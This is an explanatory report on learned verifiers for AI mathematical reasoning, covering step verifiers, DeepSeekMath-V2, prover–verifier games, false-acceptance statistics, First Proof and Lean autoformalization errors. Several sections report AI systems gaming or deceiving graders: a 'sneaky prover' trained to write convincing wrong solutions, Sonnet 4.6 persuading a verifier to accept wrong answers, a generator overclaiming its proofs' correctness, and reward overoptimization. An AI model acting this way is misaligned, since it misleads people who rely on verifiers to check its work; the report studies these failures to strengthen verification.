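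When the step verifier chose among many solutions to each problem, it was right on 78.2 percent of 500 held-out MATH problems. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions to choose from per question, it was right on 72.9 percent of the questions, compared with 63.8 percent for a final-answer verifier and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two verifiers had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison on identical solutions, with the large step verifier supplying the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels again gave better results. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods, but on easier, grade-school problems.

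### Cheaper step labels

Researchers soon automated most of the labelling. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the method behind Math-Shepherd, one of the first systems to do so. The generator completes a partial solution several times, and a program counts how many attempts reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the last step of the partial solution gets a label of 0.75. Later systems organize these attempts as a tree search, which produces more labels for the same effort.

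This label measures how likely the generator is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is valid. A strong generator may recover from a mistake, which gives the faulty step a high label. A weak one may fail after a correct step if the remaining work is difficult. Some researchers now take step labels from formal verification tools instead, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

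Even careful labels can measure more than whether a step is true. *VersaPRM* (2025), a step verifier for many subjects, labels a step good only if it is correct, fits what came before, moves in a sensible direction and is easy to verify. A correct step counts as bad if it takes a lot of effort to verify. This is a reasonable way to train a model to write readable solutions, but a user who sees a low score cannot tell whether the step is false or just hard to verify.

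### Reasoning in writing before grading

A step verifier like that of Lightman and colleagues gives its verdict in one token, so it has no room to redo a calculation or try a counterexample. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that such verifiers typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues' word problems) and MATH. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that general language models prompted to criticize each step did better than these verifiers.

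Later designs have the verifier write a rationale before it gives a label. GenPRM, a 2025 system described in *PRO-Step* (2026), does this for each step. Such a verifier can still produce a numerical score, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the probability of the token that stands for "no error" as the step's score. Users can also run the verifier many times on the same solution and compare the critiques.

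Training a verifier to write critiques is harder, because the labels cover only the verdict and nobody has written a reference critique for every solution. Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. But if the reward depends only on the final verdict, the model can be rewarded for a correct verdict even when its critique is nonsense.

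### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grading of critiques

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a grader for proofs in ordinary language. They note that rewards based on final answers don't work for proofs, which may have no final answer. They gathered 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

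The verifier reads a problem, a proof and the rubric, lists the problems it finds in the proof, and gives a grade s′. If the expert's grade was s, its reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its response has the required format. A grade of 0.5 for a proof that deserves 0 therefore earns half the reward.

If only its grade is checked, a verifier can earn the full reward for grading a bad proof correctly even if it invents the reasons. For example, it could give 0 to a proof that fails because it divides by a number that might be zero, but object to a valid induction instead. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to grade the critiques too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The meta-verifier judges whether the problems in a critique exist and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, R_meta,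 so inventing faults can reduce the reward to zero.

The average quality score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its grades stayed the same. The quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for scoring well with it, so the increase is weaker evidence of better critiques than new expert ratings would be.

The next step was to train a generator to write proofs that the verifier grades highly. When the researchers asked a generator to write a proof and check it in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made it write a proof followed by a critique of its own proof, and rewarded both:

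R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (R_score × R_meta for the self-critique)

If the verifier grades a proof 0, a generator that grades its own proof 1 gets no reward, because its grade is off by 1, while one that describes the flaws accurately gets 0.24. The generator gets the full reward of 1 when both it and the verifier grade the proof 1. Because the reward depends on the verifier's grade, a proof with an error that the verifier misses can also earn the full reward.

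As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert labelling became slower, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier writes many independent critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no critique finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and the researchers say that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks. However, if the verifier misses an error on every attempt, the flawed proof enters the next round of training as an example of a correct one.

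In a final search, DeepSeekMath-V2 kept a pool of proofs for each problem and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 of the verifier's checks or the search reached 16 rounds. Experts then graded the top proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. These results are good evidence that the verifier was useful on contest problems. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and DeepSeek had also used that verifier to train its generator.

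### Training a prover and a verifier against each other

Prover–verifier training deliberately produces proofs that fool the verifier, whereas DeepSeek's generator is meant to write good proofs and fools the verifier only by accident. Anil and colleagues proposed this training as a game in 2021, using small networks and yes-or-no questions. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-4-family models solving grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

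"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" aimed for legible solutions, meaning ones that a reader can easily check. The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways and became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

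The game has a large prover and a much smaller verifier. The prover is a single model that is instructed to be either helpful, writing a correct and convincing solution, or sneaky, writing a wrong but convincing one. The researchers use half of the problems for the prover and the other half for the verifier. Each round has two phases.

In the first phase, the verifier trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. It gives each solution a score V. For a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the loss is

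−log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small if the correct solution scores much higher. With a lead of 2 points it is 0.13, and with a deficit of 2 points it is 2.13.

In the second phase, the verifier stays fixed and the prover trains against it. The prover writes a batch of solutions to a problem in one role, and the verifier scores them. A solution that scores no better than the batch average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. For the others, the reward depends on the margin above the average:

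| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Plus the margin | Minus the margin |
| Sneaky | Minus the margin | Plus the margin |

Both models then go back to their starting weights, and the next round begins with the new solutions in the verifier's training data.

In theory, if the verifier gives some credit to a wrong solution, a sneaky prover that can produce any solution will find and submit it. This raises the verifier's loss, which the verifier can lower by changing. Kirchner and colleagues prove that when the verifier moves first and neither player can gain by changing, the verifier is complete and sound. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and nothing guarantees that training will reach a point where neither player can gain, as the researchers acknowledge.

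### What happened to accuracy and human checking

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. An early wrong solution that the verifier liked considered the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each. (Another solution from the same late stage gave November eleven days, so the progress was uneven.)

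Verifiers from later rounds were harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers from scratch to attack them, the provers needed more training steps to succeed. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on versions from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's power made the training unstable, and one as powerful as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

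Seventy-five people then made 15,983 judgments of solutions under the 45-second limit. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Human readers benefited even though the training used only a small model's approval, which makes this the most important result for the method.

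The paper's other claim about people, that the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for them to judge, has weaker support. The evidence comes from a pilot study with ten participants who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed.

Training for legibility also lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the helpful prover's accuracy as 60 percent and that of the model trained only on correctness as 80 percent. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax and suggested that it might disappear if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers.

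Using small open models, Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness and then froze it. They rewarded a translator for rewriting the solver's solution in a way that kept its answer and convinced the verifier, while a sneaky translator argued for a wrong answer. The solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9 percent. Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game reached only 22.3 percent. However, they changed several details of that game, and they think its score may also have been lower because the prover could not reason before writing its proof.

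A translator that keeps the solver's answer keeps its accuracy almost by definition, but it is unclear whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test this on people, and one of their examples raises doubts. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator's solution is shorter than the first version, but it calculates 42, then 126, and gives the answer 168 without adding the two, which is the step a reader would most want to see.

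### Why researchers choose learned verifiers

Learned verifiers are attractive mainly because they read ordinary language, so nobody has to formally define a correct medical note before checking one. Even in mathematics, a Lean proof needs a definition of every object it mentions, and Lean's library may not yet include the definitions for a new field. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) gave another reason to use learned verifiers, which was that language models were not good enough at solving complex problems formally. The Lean proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 have weakened that argument for mathematics, though not for medical notes.

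A learned verifier can also give partial credit. A kernel rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects gibberish, which gives a generator little information about how to improve. DeepSeek's verifier can score the proof with the gap at 0.5 and describe what is missing. A learned verifier can also improve with more labels or computing time, whereas a correct kernel already checks proofs without error.

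### What the training does not guarantee

Balcan and colleagues worked out what labelled examples can guarantee. Imagine choosing a verifier from a collection H of candidates, at least one of which is perfect. Pick any candidate that makes no mistakes on m labelled solutions. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new solutions is below ε, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε) × (log |H| + log(1/δ))

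where |H| is the number of candidates. The reasoning is short. A candidate with an error rate of ε or more gets through m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and there are at most |H| such candidates. For a billion candidates, an error rate of 1 percent and 99 percent confidence, about 2,500 labelled solutions are enough.

That is a surprisingly small requirement, but it applies only if the new solutions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Balcan and colleagues point out that if a model responds to each rejection by changing the faulty step and trying again until the verifier accepts, the final solution is no longer a random draw from the original source, so the 1 percent figure no longer applies. Training a generator on the verifier's scores also changes the source, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such generators can learn to exploit a step verifier's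 quirks.

Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger kind of verifier that, for most problems, accepts no faulty solution, however it was found, which is much closer to the guarantee a kernel provides. If the learner gets a small, complete set of model solutions to each training problem, the number of problems it needs still grows only with log |H|. But if problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees just one of them, picked at random, the number can grow with |H| itself. For the billion candidates, that could mean around a billion examples instead of a few thousand. In both cases, the guarantee covers only problems like those in the training set.

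*Verify to Amplify* (2026) constructs a case in which better training methods would not remove the limit. Each problem has an ambiguous step that is correct in some problems and wrong in others, with no pattern to distinguish them. A verifier that never saw a particular problem in training can only guess, so it risks either approving an error or rejecting a correct solution. Real problems have more pattern than this, which is why learned verifiers work at all, but the training objective doesn't show how much more.

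A verifier's measured error rate covers only the provers that its developers tried. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 persuaded a smaller model, acting as the verifier, to accept wrong answers to science questions in up to 9.1 percent of 198 runs. Sonnet 4.6 had been instructed to deceive but not trained against that verifier, so a prover with such training might succeed more often.

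## How often learned verifiers accept wrong answers

A learned verifier can reject a correct answer as well as accept a wrong one. It therefore has a *true-acceptance rate*, t, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, as well as a false-acceptance rate, f.

Users usually want to know the share of accepted answers that are right, which depends on t, f and how often the prover is right.

### What acceptance is worth

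Suppose a prover answers 10,000 hard questions and gets 5 percent right, so 500 answers are correct and 9,500 are wrong. A verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct answers, which is 450, and 10 percent of the wrong ones, which is 950. Only 32 percent of the 1,400 accepted answers are right. If the verifier's false-acceptance rate were 1 percent, it would accept 95 wrong answers, and 83 percent of the accepted answers would be right.

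In general, if a share p of all answers is correct, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 19. The first verifier multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 19, and the second multiplies them by 90, giving 90 to 19. Raising t from 90 to 100 percent would barely help the first verifier, because its problem is that it accepts too many wrong answers.

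If half of the prover's answers were correct, 90 percent of the first verifier's approvals would be right. A verifier's approvals can therefore be very reliable on school problems but much less reliable on research problems, even if its two error rates stay the same.

### Screening 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 that the site still marked as open in December 2025. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 of the agent's responses as potentially correct.

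Mathematicians then graded those 212. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and sorted the other 200:

| Human verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem ("meaningfully correct") | 13 | 6.5% |

The 6.5 percent figure understates how well the verifier did its job, which was to judge the reasoning. The reasoning was correct in 63 of the 200 responses, or 31.5 percent. A proof kernel would also have missed the errors in 50 of those 63, where the problem statement was flawed or Aletheia had misread it, often because it lacked information about the website's conventions.

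Of the 13, two are complete solutions that seemed to be new, and three are new solutions to part of a problem. For three more, people later found an earlier solution in print, and for the other five, Aletheia itself had found the published answer. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

Feng and colleagues do not report grades for the responses that the verifier rejected, so their study gives neither t nor f. A rougher estimate comes from the 625 problems on which Aletheia produced neither an accepted correct response nor an ambiguous one. The verifier accepted a wrong response on 137 of these, or 22 percent. This is a rate per problem, and the rate per attempt may be lower, because Aletheia can revise a proof and check it again.

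The human grades are also somewhat noisy. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant area and worked quickly to narrow the pool, and only 27 candidates went on to the specialists. The verifier's screening was still useful because it spared a small team from reading 488 responses. A team that planned to check everything anyway could tolerate two wrong responses in three, but someone who planned to rely on the verifier's approval could not.

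### What referees found at First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have not yet published. The first ten problems appeared in February 2026. *First Proof* (2026) cautions that they were not yet a benchmark, and the organizers did not formally grade the answers. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, public models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two of the proofs held up under expert review. After consulting experts, OpenAI thought six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found potential holes in at least one of the six. Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai* from the Harvard Department of Mathematics.

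The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves and collected 39 solutions to ten new problems. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three specialists, as a journal would. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best system passed on six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

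The failed proofs are hard to grade because a verifier has to notice one bad step among many good ones. Referees repeatedly found solutions that covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes by invoking "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One rejected solution to a probability problem relied on two lemmas that don't seem to appear in the sources it cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. Another solution tried to prove the opposite of the true answer and spent most of its length verifying a hypothesis that it didn't need.

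Three of the four systems were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and combine its outputs. The harnesses tried to check their citations automatically, but the referees still found many that were missing or wrong.

Results improved in the third round, which the organizers published in October 2026. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. Jiang and colleagues note that this threshold allows minor errors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a harness called ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and the other three systems four, three and none. Siege, the system with three correct solutions, declined to submit anything on five problems. Withholding answers is also a kind of verification, but two of the five solutions Siege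 did submit were still wrong.

When the prover is better, more of the answers a verifier accepts are correct. If nine answers in ten are correct, about 99 percent of accepted answers will be correct even with the verifier that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers. This helps only on problems the prover can mostly solve, and p, the share of answers that are correct, falls again when people move on to harder ones.

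### Testing graders on proofs with known errors

First Proof tested provers, but its referee reports can also be used to test graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used 16 second-round solutions on which the referees agreed. Thirteen needed major revisions and three were essentially flawless. The referees identified 24 errors, and a grader got credit for finding one only if it explained what was wrong. GPT-5.5 judged whether the explanation matched the referees'. When GPT-5.5 was also the grader, with web search and high reasoning effort, it found 54 percent of the errors in one run, and about three quarters of its objections were justified.

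A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, was also tested on two larger collections. In both tests it ran eight times, and an objection from any run counted. On Hard2Verify, which has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, the model missed around 10 percent of the faulty steps. The other collection has 100 research papers whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors, and the model missed roughly 40 percent of them. It also objected to several passages per paper that matched no disclosed error, though some of those objections may have been right.

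A grader that misses one error in a proof will still reject the proof if it finds another. But the 13 flawed First Proof solutions averaged fewer than two known errors each, so a grader that finds half the errors will probably accept some of these solutions.

Skill at solving problems doesn't automatically carry over to grading solutions. Barkallah and colleagues cite the example of Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) but was only 50 percent accurate at grading IMO proofs. That model is no longer the state of the art, but its result fits poorly with the hypothesis behind OpenAI's 2021 word-problem verifiers, that checking a proof is easier than finding one.

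Barkallah and colleagues' own method, pseudo-formalization, makes the proof easier to grade. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct, and a last step combines the objections into a verdict. In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} is a counterexample. This error is easy to miss in a long proof, but much easier to see in a module that quotes the early result right above the lemma.

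On the First Proof solutions, this method found 66 percent of the errors in one run, compared with 54 percent for direct grading. Objections from the two methods were justified about equally often. The difference in errors found could be partly luck because there were only 16 proofs, but the method also did better on the research papers with three sizes of GPT-5.4.

### Stronger graders, larger panels and shared mistakes

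Supporters of learned verifiers can argue that all these rates will fall, because developers can use stronger graders, grade each answer many times, and train the verifier on the errors it missed. The evidence supports much of this argument.

The most detailed measurements come from Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They entered the 2026 IMO with a proof-writing system built from Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open Nvidia model. They also tested three versions of the model as verifiers: the released version, one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, and one fine-tuned on written examples, including 236,360 examples of grading. All three graded each of 300 proofs eight times. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs counted as correct.

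The last column below applies the formula from the start of this section to a prover that is right 5 percent of the time.

| Verifier | Votes needed to accept | Wrong proofs accepted (f) | Correct proofs accepted (t) | Accepted proofs that are right, if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 77.2% | 11% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 35.8% | 13% |
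| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 30.9% | 27% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 18.7% | 47% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 40.6% | 11% |

The fine-tuned version accepts a seventh as many wrong proofs as the released version. This is partly because it is stricter, since it also rejects far more correct proofs, but t/f rose from 2.4 to 6.9, so it is also better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. Requiring a unanimous vote from both trained versions lowers f to 1.1 percent but rejects four in five correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accept this tradeoff because the system can revise a rejected proof and try again, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof.

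Even so, only about half of the strict panel's approvals would be right at p = 5 percent. This figure is rough because the audit set contained unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs. The panel would probably accept fewer of the wrong proofs that a prover ordinarily writes.

Adding verifiers to a vote helps only if they make different mistakes. The fine-tuned version wrongly accepted eight of the 300 proofs. The released version accepted six of those eight (75 percent), compared with 32 percent of wrong proofs overall. The reinforcement-learning version accepted two of the eight (25 percent), compared with 12 percent overall. The sample is small, but it suggests that when one version accepts a wrong proof, another is more likely to accept it too.

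The last two wrong proofs got full marks from all three versions in all 24 judgments. One had only a minor formal slip. The other relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. Adding the released version to the panel would not have caught either proof and would have led to the rejection of two correct ones.

Repeated runs of one model can be even less independent. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 54 percent chance of finding each First Proof error on each run, four runs would together find 96 percent of them. But when Barkallah and colleagues added runs to the direct grader, the share of errors it found hardly changed, because it kept finding and missing the same ones. The share found by their own method rose from 66 to 71 percent. Extra runs did find more errors on the other two collections, so repetition helps when a model overlooks errors it can recognize,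 but does little when it can't recognize that a step is wrong.

Using models from different companies should help more, but they also make some of the same mistakes. At the 2026 IMO, the official graders gave the Nvidia system 30 points out of 42. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, as did the jury of three outside models when it graded the proofs later. The whole gap came from two problems where both gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The same jury decided which proofs counted as wrong in the table, so any flawed proof that both the jury and the panel approved was recorded as a correct acceptance. The true value of f may therefore be higher than 1.1 percent.

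Models are probably least independent when they grade their own work. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *LeanMarathon* that agents were overconfident about their own output, and they designed their system so that no agent judges its own work.

### Searching until something passes

The rates so far describe one answer and one verdict. In practice a prover often makes many attempts, and the system returns one that the verifier accepts. If f is 1 percent and the prover makes 100 independent wrong attempts, the chance that the verifier rejects all of them is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore 63 percent. After 459 attempts it is 99 percent. In general it is

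1 − (1 − f)^n

for n attempts. If a problem is beyond the prover's ability, every acceptance is a false one, and more searching only makes one more likely.

Real searches produce enough proofs for even a small error rate to matter. Moshkov and colleagues' system writes 384 proofs in its first round and 192 in each later round, up to 1,728 per problem. On five of 30 test problems, it used all eight rounds without accepting a proof, whereas a verifier that accepted 1.1 percent of wrong proofs would have let through about 19 on each. Most wrong attempts are evidently easier to reject than those in the audit set. Attempts at the same problem also tend to repeat the same mistake, so the verifier may reject them all, or accept many if it misses the mistake.

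### Why optimization is worse than luck

A prover that samples at random produces different kinds of wrong answers in fixed proportions, and f, the false-acceptance rate, is an average over those kinds. Training the prover on the verifier's verdicts changes the proportions, which can raise f even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose the prover can't solve a problem, and 1 percent of its wrong answers contain a mistake that the verifier never detects. The verifier rejects all the others, so f is 1 percent. If each round of training doubles the odds of producing an answer that the verifier accepts, those odds rise from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds, and f reaches 56 percent.

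Revising an answer in response to the verifier's objections can have a similar effect, because the revision may hide a mistake instead of fixing it. Some provers may also include text meant to manipulate the verifier.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the general effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model, a learned scorer of answers, as a stand-in for human judgment, and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimized answers against the imitations, either by picking the best of many samples or by reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger imitations with more training data could be optimized against further before the large model's score began to fall.

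That work is four years old and used much weaker models. Newer results are more encouraging. Moshkov and colleagues trained the reinforcement-learning version of their prover on a learned verifier's scores and had GPT-5.5 grade its proofs on separate problems during training. Both scores improved, so the prover was getting better at writing proofs and not just at getting high scores from its own verifier. The internal score and the outside jury's score also stayed close during the IMO search.

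In both cases, though, the independent judge was another learned verifier, which can reveal that a prover is exploiting a weakness specific to its own verifier, but not one that both verifiers share. The official IMO graders were the only humans who checked the competition proofs, and they found the two-point gap.

The most direct defence is to train the verifier on wrong answers it has accepted. In OpenAI's prover–verifier game, verifiers trained on earlier deceptive solutions were harder for new provers to fool. But each new version of the verifier stays fixed until its developers update it, so a new prover can learn to fool it. The developers need that prover's solutions to find the wrong answers the verifier still accepts.

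### What a perfect test result establishes

Suppose that developers test a verifier on n wrong answers and it rejects every one. Its false-acceptance rate could still be above zero. With a rate of f, the chance of a perfect result on n independent answers is (1 − f)^n. This equals 5 percent when n × f is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. If f were higher than that, a perfect result would happen less than one time in twenty. The developers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

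f is below about 3/n

If a verifier rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, the result supports a false acceptance rate below 1 percent. Supporting a rate below one in a million would require the same result on 3 million answers, all known to be wrong. This bound is the simplest case of Balcan and colleagues' formula for choosing a verifier from a collection, where the collection has only one verifier.

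Current benchmarks of research proofs are far too small to support strong claims about how often verifiers accept wrong answers. The First Proof set has 13 flawed proofs, and a grader that rejected all of them could still have a false-acceptance rate of 21 percent.

The test answers also have to be independent, but wrong proofs of the same theorem may all contain the same error. Moshkov and colleagues used 300 proofs from only 30 problems, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole problems instead of single proofs. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0 to 2.7 percent for the strict panel's 1.1 percent, and 18 to 45 percent for the released version's 31.6 percent.

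Finally, like Balcan and colleagues' formula, the bound applies only to answers drawn in the same way as the test answers. GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90 percent of the errors in competition solutions but a much smaller share of those in research papers. After any change to the prover, including further training, the developers need experts to mark a fresh set of its answers, even though they built the verifier to avoid that work.

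## Translating a claim into a formal statement

A proof kernel doesn't have a learned verifier's error rates, which users must measure, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement. If that statement differs from what the user meant, the user has a valid proof of some other claim. This happens easily even in ordinary language. For example, most of Aletheia's correct responses to the Erdős problems solved a problem that Erdős had not intended. With Lean, someone also has to translate the claim into a formal statement, which can introduce more errors.

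### From an English sentence to a Lean statement

Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, with the Mathlib library, it looks like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h2 : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce a natural number n and two hypotheses, that n is greater than 2 and that n is even. The second line states the conclusion that n is the sum of two primes, p and q. The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. Even for this short sentence, the translator had to choose a kind of number, two library definitions, the hypotheses and the logical form.

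*Autoformalization* is translation of this kind by an AI system. The simplest method is to ask a model once for a Lean statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) also built an agent around GPT-5.2 that could request a draft from a specialized translation model, look up names in Mathlib, and run Lean to see its error messages. The agent could revise the statement for up to 24 steps.

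A translation is *faithful* if the formal statement means the same as the informal one. This is stricter than logical equivalence. Any two proved theorems trivially imply each other, but 2 + 2 = 4 does not mean the same as Fermat's Last Theorem.

It can also be unclear whether a translation should follow the wording of a statement or what its author meant. Nine of the textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues collected are false as printed. One of them, about products of topological spaces, fails if one of the spaces is empty. Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing condition, which the textbook's author presumably intended, while GPT-6 Astra translated the sentence as written.

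### How translations go wrong

A translator can write hypotheses that cannot all hold together.

```
theorem anything (p : ℕ) (h4 : p = 4) (hp : p.Prime) : 0 = 1 := by
  subst h4
  norm_num at hp
```

The theorem states that if p is 4 and p is prime, then 0 = 1. The first tactic replaces p with 4, and the second computes that 4 is not prime. This contradicts the hypothesis that p is prime, so Lean would accept any other conclusion in place of 0 = 1.

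Contradictions in real translations are harder to see. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school with 360 people, 15 of whom take none of three subjects. The translation put all 360 in at least one subject, but also required 360 minus the number taking at least one subject to be 15. Lean therefore accepted proofs that 115 people take physics and that 125 do, although the right answer is 110.

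Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, and division by zero gives 0, because these operations have to return a value for every input.

```
example : (0 - 1 + 1 : ℕ) = 1 := rfl
example : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

On paper, 0 − 1 + 1 is 0, and no fraction has a reciprocal of 0. Both lines are correct Lean.

One competition problem describes a strictly increasing sequence, with a condition on terms 2k − 1, 2k and 2k + 1 for every positive k. The translation that Lin and colleagues examined also allowed k = 0. Lean evaluates 2 × 0 − 1 as 0 in the natural numbers, so the condition forced the first two terms to be equal, which contradicts the requirement that the sequence increase. Because the assumptions contradicted each other, Lean accepted both 1 and 504 as the answer.

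Mathlib similarly defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. One algebra exercise in Zhang and colleagues' collection is to prove that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In the exercise, the set is a matrix group, so all its members are invertible. The Lean version omitted this requirement, which made the statement false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity.

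A weakened conclusion can turn a hard problem into an easy one. If the translator of Goldbach's conjecture forgets to say that q is prime, the proof takes one line:

```
theorem goldbach_easy (n : ℕ) (h2 : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n = p + q :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

The proof takes p to be 2 and q to be whatever is left. GPT-5.2's agent made a similar mistake with a theorem about functions on the complex plane. One condition was that the function takes every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists. Such a loop always exists, so the condition had no effect.

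A wrong definition affects every statement that uses it.

```
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

example : MyPrime 1 := fun d h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

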